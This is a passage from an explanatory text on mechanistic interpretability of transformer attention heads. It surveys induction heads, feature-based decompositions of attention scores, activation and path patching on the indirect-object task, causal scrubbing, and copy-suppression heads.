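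K-composition makes induction heads possible. Take a sequence of the form A B … A, such as "Aunt Sally … Aunt", where B is a good guess for the next token. In the simplest version, two heads produce this guess:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at B now encodes B and also the fact that A came just before it.
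2. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer computes a query from A.
3. Its key matrix reads the part of the stream where the first head wrote, so the key at B represents A.
4. The query matches this key, and the softmax puts most of the attention on B.
5. The OV circuit copies B, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

The first A doesn't attract attention, because its key represents whatever token came before it. If the first head puts all its weight one position back, its contribution to the induction head's score at position *j* is

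$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top \left( W_E^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}$$

Here *t<sub>i</sub>* represents the token at position *i*, *W<sub>QK</sub>* is the product of the induction head's query and key matrices, and *W<sub>OV</sub><sup>prev</sup>* is the product of the first head's output and value matrices. The induction head attends to position *j*, but the score depends on the token at *j* − 1. If the matrix in brackets gives its highest scores when the tokens at *i* and *j* − 1 are the same, the rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

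The account predicts that the matrix in brackets should match tokens with themselves and the OV table should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of a two-layer model on these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are high. They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their large K-composition, but a large matrix can just as well have negative eigenvalues, and nothing about the selection favored copying. They also ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the token that was about to recur.

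Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had measured composition. The corrected figures still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account therefore simplifies even this small model.

Induction heads support the case for reading weights. In the simplest version, two heads together predict B when A recurs after an earlier "A B". Switching off either head removes the prediction, so both would have the same ablation score on repeated text. The weights show that one head records the previous token at each position, while the other uses that record to find and copy B. Gradients can also mislead here. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head attends strongly to B, its softmax is saturated, so small changes in the key barely affect its attention. A gradient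 method may then attribute little of the prediction to the first A, even though the match depends on it.

Completing the sentence about the drink depends on Q-composition. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits weight matrices into parts and relates them to what the model represents, traces the signal from head to head. A head in an early layer detects that "John" has occurred before and writes a signal for a repeated token. Later heads use that signal to attend to the repeated name, and their output feeds the queries of "name mover" heads, which move "Mary" to the final position. A name mover's own weights therefore only partly explain why it picks "Mary", and a researcher also has to know what the earlier heads wrote.

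### Scoring heads for matching and copying

Weights are much harder to analyze in large models, where feed-forward layers come between the heads, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by its behavior on random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The paper scores each head on both properties, averaging over ten examples.

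The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start token. It is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. (The paper's appendix says the tokens before those occurrences, which doesn't fit the main definition.) For the copying score, the researchers ran the model on 25 random tokens and multiplied the head's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on every logit. They subtracted the mean, set negative values to zero, calculated what share of the remaining increase went to the token the head was attending to, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1.

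The prefix-matching score depends only on the attention pattern, so it doesn't measure what the head writes or how it finds the right position. Because the sequence repeats every 25 tokens, the token that followed the last occurrence is always 24 positions back. A head that always looked 24 positions back would score well without matching anything. Elhage and colleagues mention a less contrived alternative in which the head does arithmetic on positions, which is possible in models that store each token's position in the residual stream. Such a head would produce the same attention pattern with different weights.

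The copying score doesn't measure where the head attends or any effect that passes through later components. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't measure the size of the effect either. If two heads each raise only the attended token's logit, one by 0.02 and the other by 2.0, they get the same score. The score also doesn't cover looser kinds of copying. Elhage and colleagues saw heads in slightly larger models that seem to copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun, but those heads don't necessarily raise the logit of the word they attend to.

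In small attention-only models, where both kinds of measurement are possible, the scores agree well with the weights. The copying score correlates with the share of positive eigenvalues in the OV table. To check prefix matching, the researchers took the matrix in brackets above for every earlier head, weighted it by how much that head attends to the previous token, added the weighted matrices together, and summed the eigenvalues of the result. This sum correlates with the prefix-matching score. The researchers did not make these checks in larger models, so a high score there shows that a head behaves like an induction head but not that it uses the same mechanism.

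### Writing the score as a sum over features

In a large model, the vector at a token in a middle layer may encode that the token is a name, that it belongs to someone's aunt, or that it is the right answer to a question. A table of single tokens can't describe a match between such properties, but the attention score can be split into terms. Apart from a constant scale factor, the score is the product of the vector at the current position, the matrix *W<sub>QK</sub>* and the vector at the earlier position, so writing either the vectors or the matrix as a sum makes the score a sum too. If people can recognize the parts of the vectors or matrix, the terms show what the head is matching on.

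Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the vectors. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, ideally has one meaning. If the vector at position *i* is

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\, v_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

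with *f<sub>m</sub>*(*i*) the strength of feature *m*, *v<sub>m</sub>* its direction, *b* a fixed vector and *ε<sub>i</sub>* whatever the dictionary misses, then the score is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\, \left(v_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n\right) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum pairs a feature at the current position with one at the earlier position, and a researcher can list the terms from largest to smallest.

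In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has read about "Aunt Sally" and must complete a second "Aunt". The heads that moved "Sally" combined two rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending to names of aunts and uncles. To check this, the researchers took the heads that did most to connect the two positions, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the input to those heads' keys, leaving everything else about the token the same. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

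The previous-token step was also more complicated than in the two-layer model. The heads that moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally" mostly matched a feature for first names with a feature for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." On this prompt, their attention seems to have depended on the title as well as, or instead of, its position. Kamath and colleagues had left the effect of position out of their analysis, so they could not determine how much each contributed.

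The researchers learned more about individual heads by asking a model whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance" heads, which attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads, which do so when they clash. They had expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in concordance heads and lowered it in discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted as predicted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of *W<sub>QK</sub>* were mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads, which supports the explanation without relying on the feature dictionary. The same heads also distinguished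 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

Kamath and colleagues name heads after what they do on the prompt being studied, and don't expect them to do only that on other prompts. HeadVis, a tool described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, shows a head's attention patterns and outputs alongside its feature pairs, partly because a head's behavior on one dataset can differ considerably from its behavior on a broad range of text.

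Other researchers have used features to get closer to explicit rules. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) treats each term as a template of the form "if one feature is active now and another was active earlier, some output feature becomes more or less likely." In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply a feature's direction by the query and key matrices of each head in the next layer. The query product shows how the feature changes what its position attends to, and the key product shows how it changes which positions attend to that position. Neither calculation needs any text. To test a prediction from these products, they set the feature to zero on a prompt where it is active and see what changes. They find that features take part in attention most in the middle layers.

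### Isolating one property by comparison

A researcher who already suspects what a head matches on doesn't need a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect a head's queries *q* together with two sets of keys *k*. The keys in one set match the query on the property of interest, those in the other don't, and the two sets are otherwise alike. They average the product of query and key over each set and subtract:

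$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Everything the two sets share cancels out. A singular value decomposition of Δ*C*, which breaks the matrix into pairs of directions ordered by strength, then shows which query and key directions carry the property and how many there are.

They used this to distinguish two rules that a head might follow. A prompt states that the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z, and so on for nine items, then asks which box the jam is in. The head could use order and attend to the second box because jam was the second item. Or it could use the word itself and attend to the box paired with "jam". Both rules lead to box Z, so the attention pattern on one prompt can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't distinguish "the second name" from "the name that occurs once".

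Lee and colleagues examined nine heads of Llama 3.1 8B that often attended to the correct box. They isolated order by always asking about the same item but shuffling where it appeared. They isolated the word by pairing each prompt with a copy that replaced jam with a different item, such as a pen, in both the statement and the question. Order usually took up two or three directions, and the word nine or ten.

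The researchers then tested the directions by swapping the keys of the right box and another box along only those directions. Swapping either property moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, and swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. These heads therefore use both rules. The order directions also worked for items not used to find them, which is evidence that the directions represent order in general.

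A similar test on heads that pick out items of one category, such as fruits, from a list moved only part of the attention, so those heads must also match on something that Lee and colleagues had not isolated. The method can find only the properties a researcher thinks to compare. In small models trained on known properties, it recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all of them. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties shared directions and the method could not separate them properly.

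### Splitting the weights themselves

The query-key matrix can also supply its own parts. A singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of paired directions *u<sub>k</sub>* and *v<sub>k</sub>* with strengths *σ<sub>k</sub>*, which makes the score

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \left(x_i^\top u_k\right) \sigma_k \left(v_k^\top x_j\right)$$

Each pair works like a channel through which the head attends to earlier positions containing *v<sub>k</sub>*, to the extent that *u<sub>k</sub>* is present at the current one. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also split each vector into the outputs of the earlier components that produced it. Every combination of one component and one channel is a possible reason for the head's attention. They rank these "signals" by their influence on the attention weight and remove them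 from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation. Most of the signals they found this way used a single channel.

They applied this to the sentence about the drink and variations on it. In GPT-2 small, the signals that heads received depended on the order of the names, and different signals corresponded to different ways of identifying the right name. A head that attends to "Mary" in both orders may therefore be responding to different signals in each, which someone who looked only at its attention patterns would miss. This makes a head's rule harder to find, since the rule may have several parts that apply to different prompts.

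A channel may not have a meaning a person would recognize. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, then tested whether the description fit those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is lenient because a description can pass by carrying only some information. The decomposition is also limited to perpendicular channels, and to no more of them than the head has dimensions, whereas a model may use more properties than that, with overlapping directions.

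Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this limit by learning the parts. They split each weight matrix of a model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces, or subcomponents. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed on any one input. It also requires the model's output to survive when an adversarial search removes the unneeded pieces in the most damaging combination it can find. Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score. For head *h* and a distance of *τ* tokens,

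$$W_{QK,\tau}^{h} = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c} \left( U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^{h} \right) V_{K,c'}^\top$$

The vectors *V* determine what each piece reads from the residual stream, the vectors *U* determine what it contributes to the query or key of head *h*, and *R<sub>τ</sub>* accounts for distance.

The model has a second-layer head that puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so by its attention pattern it is a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that are active on almost every token and interact most strongly at short distances. But these two pieces direct attention to recent tokens in several heads of the layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The same head also helps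 direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Its query piece does this, across several heads, by interacting at longer distances with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets.

If this is typical, "what does this head compute?" may be the wrong question, because one computation can be spread over several heads and one head can take part in several computations. Ablating a whole head would then remove part of several computations and leave the rest of each one running. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe related work on attention superposition, which they first demonstrated in a toy model. Bushnaq and colleagues' result also complicates the contrast between reading weights and ablation, since their method relies on ablation to decide where one piece ends and another begins.

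### Bias, position and error

The formula for the attention score leaves out some things that real models do. Many add a fixed bias to the query and the key, which gives

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top b_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every earlier position, so the softmax cancels them. The second term varies by position, so it increases attention to some positions whatever the current token is. Elhage and colleagues handle biases by adding a dimension to the residual stream that always equals one, which turns the bias into an ordinary weight. The fixed vector in Kamath and colleagues' dictionary has a similar effect. On a multiple-choice question, some heads attended to the right answer partly because of this vector on the query side, which suggests that they favor correct answers even when nobody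 has asked a question.

Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, makes query-key weights harder to interpret. It rotates queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions in the text. The score then depends on the distance between them, so a head has a different query-key matrix for every distance. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the rotation in their formula as *R<sub>τ</sub>* and plot how each interaction changes with distance, which let them recognize the pair that attends to recent tokens. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the vectors instead, which leaves one matrix per head to decompose.

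Most models also rescale the residual stream before each attention layer, by an amount that depends on everything in it. Elhage and colleagues ignore this step. Liu and Deng apply it to each feature on its own, which only approximates what happens when many features are active together.

A learned dictionary adds errors of its own, and the terms containing *ε* can hide the part of the explanation that someone wants. Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the date 1945, but couldn't fully trace how the model had computed that feature, because error terms obscured what it received from other tokens. These errors can be large. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used one dictionary for all the layers of a small story-writing model and replaced the output of a feed-forward layer with the dictionary's version. This preserved over 90% of the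 layer's benefit in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. Dictionaries for other models may do much better, but a list of feature pairs will still omit whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

### Competition between positions

Even a perfect account of one score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because the softmax compares the scores of all positions. Suppose the head in the running example gives "Mary" a score of 5.0 and the first token a score of 3.6, with all other scores too low to matter. The difference of 1.4 gives "Mary" a weight of 0.80. Suppose also that one feature pair contributes 3.0 at both positions and another contributes 2.0 at "Mary" alone. The first pair is the largest term at "Mary", but removing it lowers both scores equally and leaves the weight at 0.80. Removing the second pair lowers the weight to 0.35, and the head's contribution to the logit difference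 falls from 2.0 to 0.89.

Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms, including negative ones, at every position, so they have the information needed to explain the competition between positions. But they have to search by hand for the terms that keep attention away from the other positions. The softmax also makes scores hard to compare. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to put the scores of different current tokens on one scale, and Bushnaq and colleagues have to standardize the interactions within each head before comparing heads.

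Franco and colleagues account for the competition between positions by recalculating the whole row of attention weights when they remove a signal, so a signal counts only if it favors the chosen position over the others. This criterion concerns only where the heads attend. An earlier version of their method, which used a linear approximation to the softmax, traced an average of 688 components in Gemma 2 2B on the sentence about the drink, and the new version needs 87 to explain the attention. In a separate test, removing some of the signals from the model often changed how well it chose the right name, though the removal barely altered the residual stream.

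## The view that a role claim needs a test of the specific computation

Kamath and colleagues used the features that some heads matched to explain how those heads found "Sally". They still tested the explanation by removing one of those features from the keys and leaving everything else unchanged. On the third view of what counts as evidence, a claim about a head's role needs this kind of experiment, even if the head has a large ablation score and clear weights.

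On this view, a claim about a mechanism predicts the results of particular changes. If a head reads the name that occurs only once and copies it, then repeating a different name should move the head's attention. Making the head read "John" should raise the logit of "John", and changing "store" to "office" in the prompt should have no effect. A rival explanation will share some of these predictions, so the useful experiments are those for which the two predict different results. Zeroing the head is seldom one of them, because it removes the head's entire output and nearly all the rivals predict the same damage. Weights are a good source of predictions, but a researcher who multiplies weight matrices chooses the input vectors, and the vectors that reach the head in a real run may contain something else that matters.

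Changing one part of a head's computation can distinguish the three heads in the running example that share an ablation score of 0.566 nats. Suppose a researcher overrides each head's attention weights but leaves its OV circuit unchanged, and suppose each head treats the two names alike. The table shows what each head then adds to the logit difference.

| Attention weights | Puts 0.8 on "Mary", raises what it reads | Puts 0.2 on "Mary", raises it four times as strongly | Puts 0.8 on "John", lowers what it reads |
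|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Swapped between the two names | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| All on "Mary" | 2.5 | 10.0 | −2.5 |

Swapping the attention weights shows that each head's contribution depends on where it reads, which zeroing couldn't show. Swapping doesn't distinguish the heads from one another, but putting all the weight on "Mary" does. Even a very precise intervention can't distinguish between explanations that all predict the same result.

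### Copying activations from one sentence to another

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Their main tool was a refinement of activation patching, which works like this:

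1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a second one with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second sentence.
3. Let all later components respond, and see how far the logit difference falls.

The second sentence has names and verbs in the same places, but none of the names is the obvious answer. The patch therefore removes information about who is in the sentence and who appears twice but keeps the information that a certain word is a name, whereas zeroing the head would remove both.

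Activation patching measures a total effect, so a head can score highly because its output feeds another head that performs the rest of the computation. Path patching restricts the change to one connection, from a sending head to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or only the queries, keys or values of a later head.

1. Save the activations for both sentences, as before.
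2. Run the original sentence with the sender's output taken from the second sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. Feed-forward layers recompute.
3. Save what the receiver would now contain.
4. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver changed to that saved value, and let everything after it respond.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is close to the sender's direct effect as McGrath and colleagues define it. The two can differ because feed-forward layers between the sender and the receiver can respond to the change.

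### Identifying the name movers

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first patched the path from each head to the logits at the final position, and found that only a few heads near the end of the model had a large effect. Patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching either of two others raised it, so those two normally work against the right answer.

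At this point Wang and colleagues knew that the three helpful heads acted on the output directly, but not how. The heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary", so the researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. Across 500 examples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed toward that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also took the residual stream at each name after the first feed-forward layer and passed it through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, as if the head had attended to that name alone. The name was among the top five resulting logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

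The claim needed all of this evidence. The two harmful heads attend to names in the same way as the other three, so attention patterns alone would have put all five in one group. The OV test shows that a head would copy a name if it read one, but not that it reads "Mary" here or that its output matters. Patching shows that the output matters, but it would have given the same kind of result for a head that lowered "John" without reading "Mary".

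Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much about which name will be repeated, so they patched paths into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. When their contribution to the queries came from the second sentence, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" toward the first "John". Wang and colleagues call these four S-inhibition heads, because they normally reduce attention to the subject, "John".

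The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". They could be passing on the name itself, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs, or the position of the first "John", so that the name movers avoid that position whatever word is there. Both lead to "Mary" in the original sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two possibilities by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both had changed. For example, exchanging the first two names keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first occurrence to where "Mary" had been. The table shows the logit difference after each patch.

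| Repeated name in the other sentence | Same position | Position exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results are close to a sum of two effects. If *P* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the exchanged one, and *N* is 1, 0 or −1 going down the rows, then

$$d \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,N$$

with an average error of about 7% of the original logit difference. The heads pass on both signals, and position counts for more than twice as much. "Read the name that occurs only once" is therefore a fair description of what the model achieves, but the name movers themselves do something simpler. They read a name while avoiding a place and a word that earlier heads have marked.

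Patching the S-inhibition heads' values led Wang and colleagues further back, to two heads that attend to the earlier copy of a repeated word and two induction heads. The induction heads were supplying a pointer to a place in the sentence, not the name one might expect from heads known for copying tokens. When Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of all four heads from sentences with an altered position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names and kept the positions, it fell by less than 8% as much. They did not work out from the weights how the induction heads produce this pointer.

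The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. With every other head replaced by its average output, it kept 87% of the logit difference. But a search for sets of heads to remove found some that affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09. The explanation therefore leaves out parts of the model that can do the task, even though most of the roles in it passed specific tests. (Some heads copy names to the output only after the name movers have been removed.)

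The explanation can also be used to predict errors on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

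### Predicting an answer that neither prompt has

In most patching experiments, the result to look for is the second prompt's answer. This can be ambiguous, since a head that carries the finished answer and a head that carries a step toward it will both move the output in that direction. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem with a clever choice of prompts. They gave Llama 3 70B two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, using arbitrary tokens. In words, a pair of prompts might look like this:

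| Pattern | Examples | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat dog cat, sun map sun | pen cup | pen |
| ABB | dog cat cat, map sun sun | cup pen | pen |

Both prompts have the same answer, "pen". If a head represents "the next item repeats the second one" on the ABB prompt, copying its output into the ABA prompt should make the model answer "cup", which is wrong for both prompts. If the head only carries the word "pen", copying its output would not change the answer.

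Yang and colleagues found two groups of heads with the predicted effect. One group, in early layers, acted at the last word of each example, and the other, in middle layers, acted at the end of the prompt. Using a different pair of prompts, with the same pattern but the last two words exchanged, they found a third group in later layers that retrieves the actual word. The attention patterns fit these roles. For instance, heads in the third group attended to the word the model was about to produce.

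They used ablation only after that, to check that the model needed the heads. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as they removed the highest-scoring heads in each group. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. The middle-layer heads complete patterns of roles much as induction heads complete patterns of tokens, but the scores for the two kinds of head had a correlation of only 0.13, so a search for ordinary induction heads would have missed most of the middle-layer heads. The outputs of the middle-layer heads also retained some information about the particular words, so the word "abstract" is only approximate.

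### Changing only where a head reads

Ablation can also separate reading from writing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes two versions. A full ablation sets a head's output to zero and lets everything later respond. A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

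In a pattern-preserving ablation, later heads attend to the same positions as before, but the vectors they move no longer include the ablated head's output. Comparing this with full ablation can distinguish heads that have the same score under full ablation, such as the previous-token head and the induction head in "Aunt Sally … Aunt". A pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head should leave most of the prediction intact, because the induction head still attends to "Sally" and copies it. The same ablation of the induction head removes the copying.

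*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses pattern-preserving ablation for its main results. In small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement in predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text seemed to come from induction heads. Because the attention patterns were frozen, this result is about the heads' outputs. Results are harder to interpret in models with feed-forward layers, because removing a head can disturb those layers even if the head had no meaningful role in them.

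A more direct way to test a rule for where a head attends is to replace its attention pattern with the one the rule predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports such a test on two-layer attention-only models in a comment published with the same paper. The researchers measured how much of the loss difference between ablating the head and leaving it intact each rule recovered. Making the previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the form A B … A. This recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The previous-token rule is thus an almost complete account of where that head attends. The standard description of an induction head leaves about 35% of the head's effect unexplained, and the extended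 rule leaves about a quarter.

Researchers can also take the replacement pattern from another moment in the same run. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied Molmo-7B, a vision-language model that counts objects by writing each one's coordinates in turn. As it wrote, its attention moved from object to object, most accurately in layer 19. This movement could have been a by-product of some other process that chose the coordinates. To test this, they replaced the attention map the model used while writing one object's coordinates with the map it used for a second object. The image stayed the same, so the swap changed only where the model attended. The model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect also peaked in layer 19, where a small set of heads was responsible.

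Similar swaps suggest that the model keeps a record of how far it has counted. When Haputhanthri and colleagues substituted the map of an object later in the sequence, the model continued from that object and skipped those in between. When they substituted an earlier object's map, the model went on to the objects it had not yet counted. If it always continued from the last object it had attended to, it would have counted some objects twice.

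### Resampling whatever should not matter

Each of these experiments tests one prediction. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a whole hypothesis at once. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that certain activations could come from a different input without affecting the model's behavior. The researcher replaces all of these activations with ones from other inputs and checks whether the model's behavior stays the same.

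One hypothesis is that the head in the running example reads the name that occurs only once and copies it. If that is all the head does, its output on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" could be replaced by its output on any other sentence in which "Mary" is the name that occurs once, such as "After Mary and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to". The replacement would still add 2.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the loss would stay at 0.127 nats. If the head actually reads and copies the second name in the sentence, the replacement would raise the logit of "Tom" instead, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would fall to zero, and the loss would rise to 0.693 nats.

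A common summary is the share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here *L*<sub>random</sub> is the loss when the borrowed output comes from an arbitrary sentence. In this example, that loss is also 0.693. If "Mary" comes second in half of the borrowed sentences, a head that reads the second name will score 50%. A middling score can therefore mean that the hypothesis works for some inputs and fails completely for others.

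A high score can also mislead, because a vague hypothesis passes more easily. If a researcher claims that everything about the sentence matters, there is nothing to replace and the score is 100%. The score is informative only when considered with how much the researcher could replace. Redwood Research used the method to refine an account of how a small language model does induction, and to study how another model checks whether parentheses balance. Geiger (2025) shows that causal scrubbing, activation patching and path patching all fit into a single mathematical theory, in which researchers compare a network with a simpler causal model by intervening on both.

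### A head that suppresses copying

One of the two heads that worked against the right answer in Wang and colleagues' study was head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or L10H7. On that task alone it looks like a defect. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, set out to explain what it does on ordinary text, and proposed a rule with three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
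2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right answer, "war", more likely.

They first sampled from the 5% of predictions for which the head was most useful, and found that 80% of the sample fit the rule. In the cases that fit, the token was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

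The weights supported both halves of the rule. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. On real text, the figure was 78.24% for tokens that received more than a tenth of the head's attention. For the QK circuit, they used a predicted token as the query, and the same token got the highest attention score in the vocabulary 95.72% of the time.

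The QK result had a rival explanation. GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to represent tokens and to predict them, so the head might simply attend to copies of the current token. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the current token as the query, the match was much weaker.

They then removed everything the head does except the rule. The head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it reads, and they changed the sum in two ways:

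- They kept a token's vector only if that token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the others with their averages.
- From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that lowered the logit of the token it came from.

To measure what was left, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. They calculated how far the predictions moved from the original model's when only the rule remained (*D*<sub>rule</sub>), and how far they moved when the head's whole direct effect was replaced by its average (*D*<sub>mean</sub>):

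$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

The rule explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting which tokens the head could use left 95.2% of the effect, and restricting what it could write left 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where the head had the greatest effect, the rule explained 88.1%.

This is much stronger evidence for a role than an ablation score, because the experiment would have failed if the head mostly did something else. But the 76.9% is less impressive given that the same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though L10H7 had the highest score. The result also depends on the measure. The rule explained 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when McDougall and colleagues used the size of the change at each token, so that gains and losses couldn't cancel.

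The evidence is also better for what the head writes than for why it attends where it does. The main experiment filtered the tokens but kept the head's real attention weights for those that passed. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the residual stream predicted each token, which preserved 25% of the head's effect. Many of the failures involved capitalized words and close relatives of the predicted word. When the researchers allowed for related words and fitted two numbers for each token, the figure rose to 61%. Something else in the query also affects the head's attention, and they don't know what it represents.

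### The need for matched inputs

Patching can detect only what differs between two inputs. The sentences Wang and colleagues compared had names in the same places, so a head that only detects whether a token is a name would give the same output for both sentences in a pair and appear to do nothing. They also had to use one-token names and 15 fixed templates to make the positions line up, and ordinary text seldom comes in such pairs.

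A poor match can make the results hard to interpret. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles, called jets, according to whether a top quark produced them. The transformer multiplies each head's output by a learned number. When this number was set to zero, two heads were about equally important, with effects of 1.49 and 1.47 on the logit difference. Patching suggested that their roles differed. On a scale where 1 means that a head's output restores the original result, one head scored 4.25 and the other −2.48. Rai and Ganguly call the first a source of information and the second a relay.

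However, the jets Rai and Ganguly used for comparison changed the average logit difference by only 0.068, and they divided every effect by that number. The score of 4.25 therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.29, in a model whose average outputs for the two kinds of jet are about six apart. The scores kept the same signs when the jets were altered a second way, which is some reassurance. Rai and Ganguly also call the measurement path patching, but it doesn't isolate a direct effect, because the other components were free to respond.

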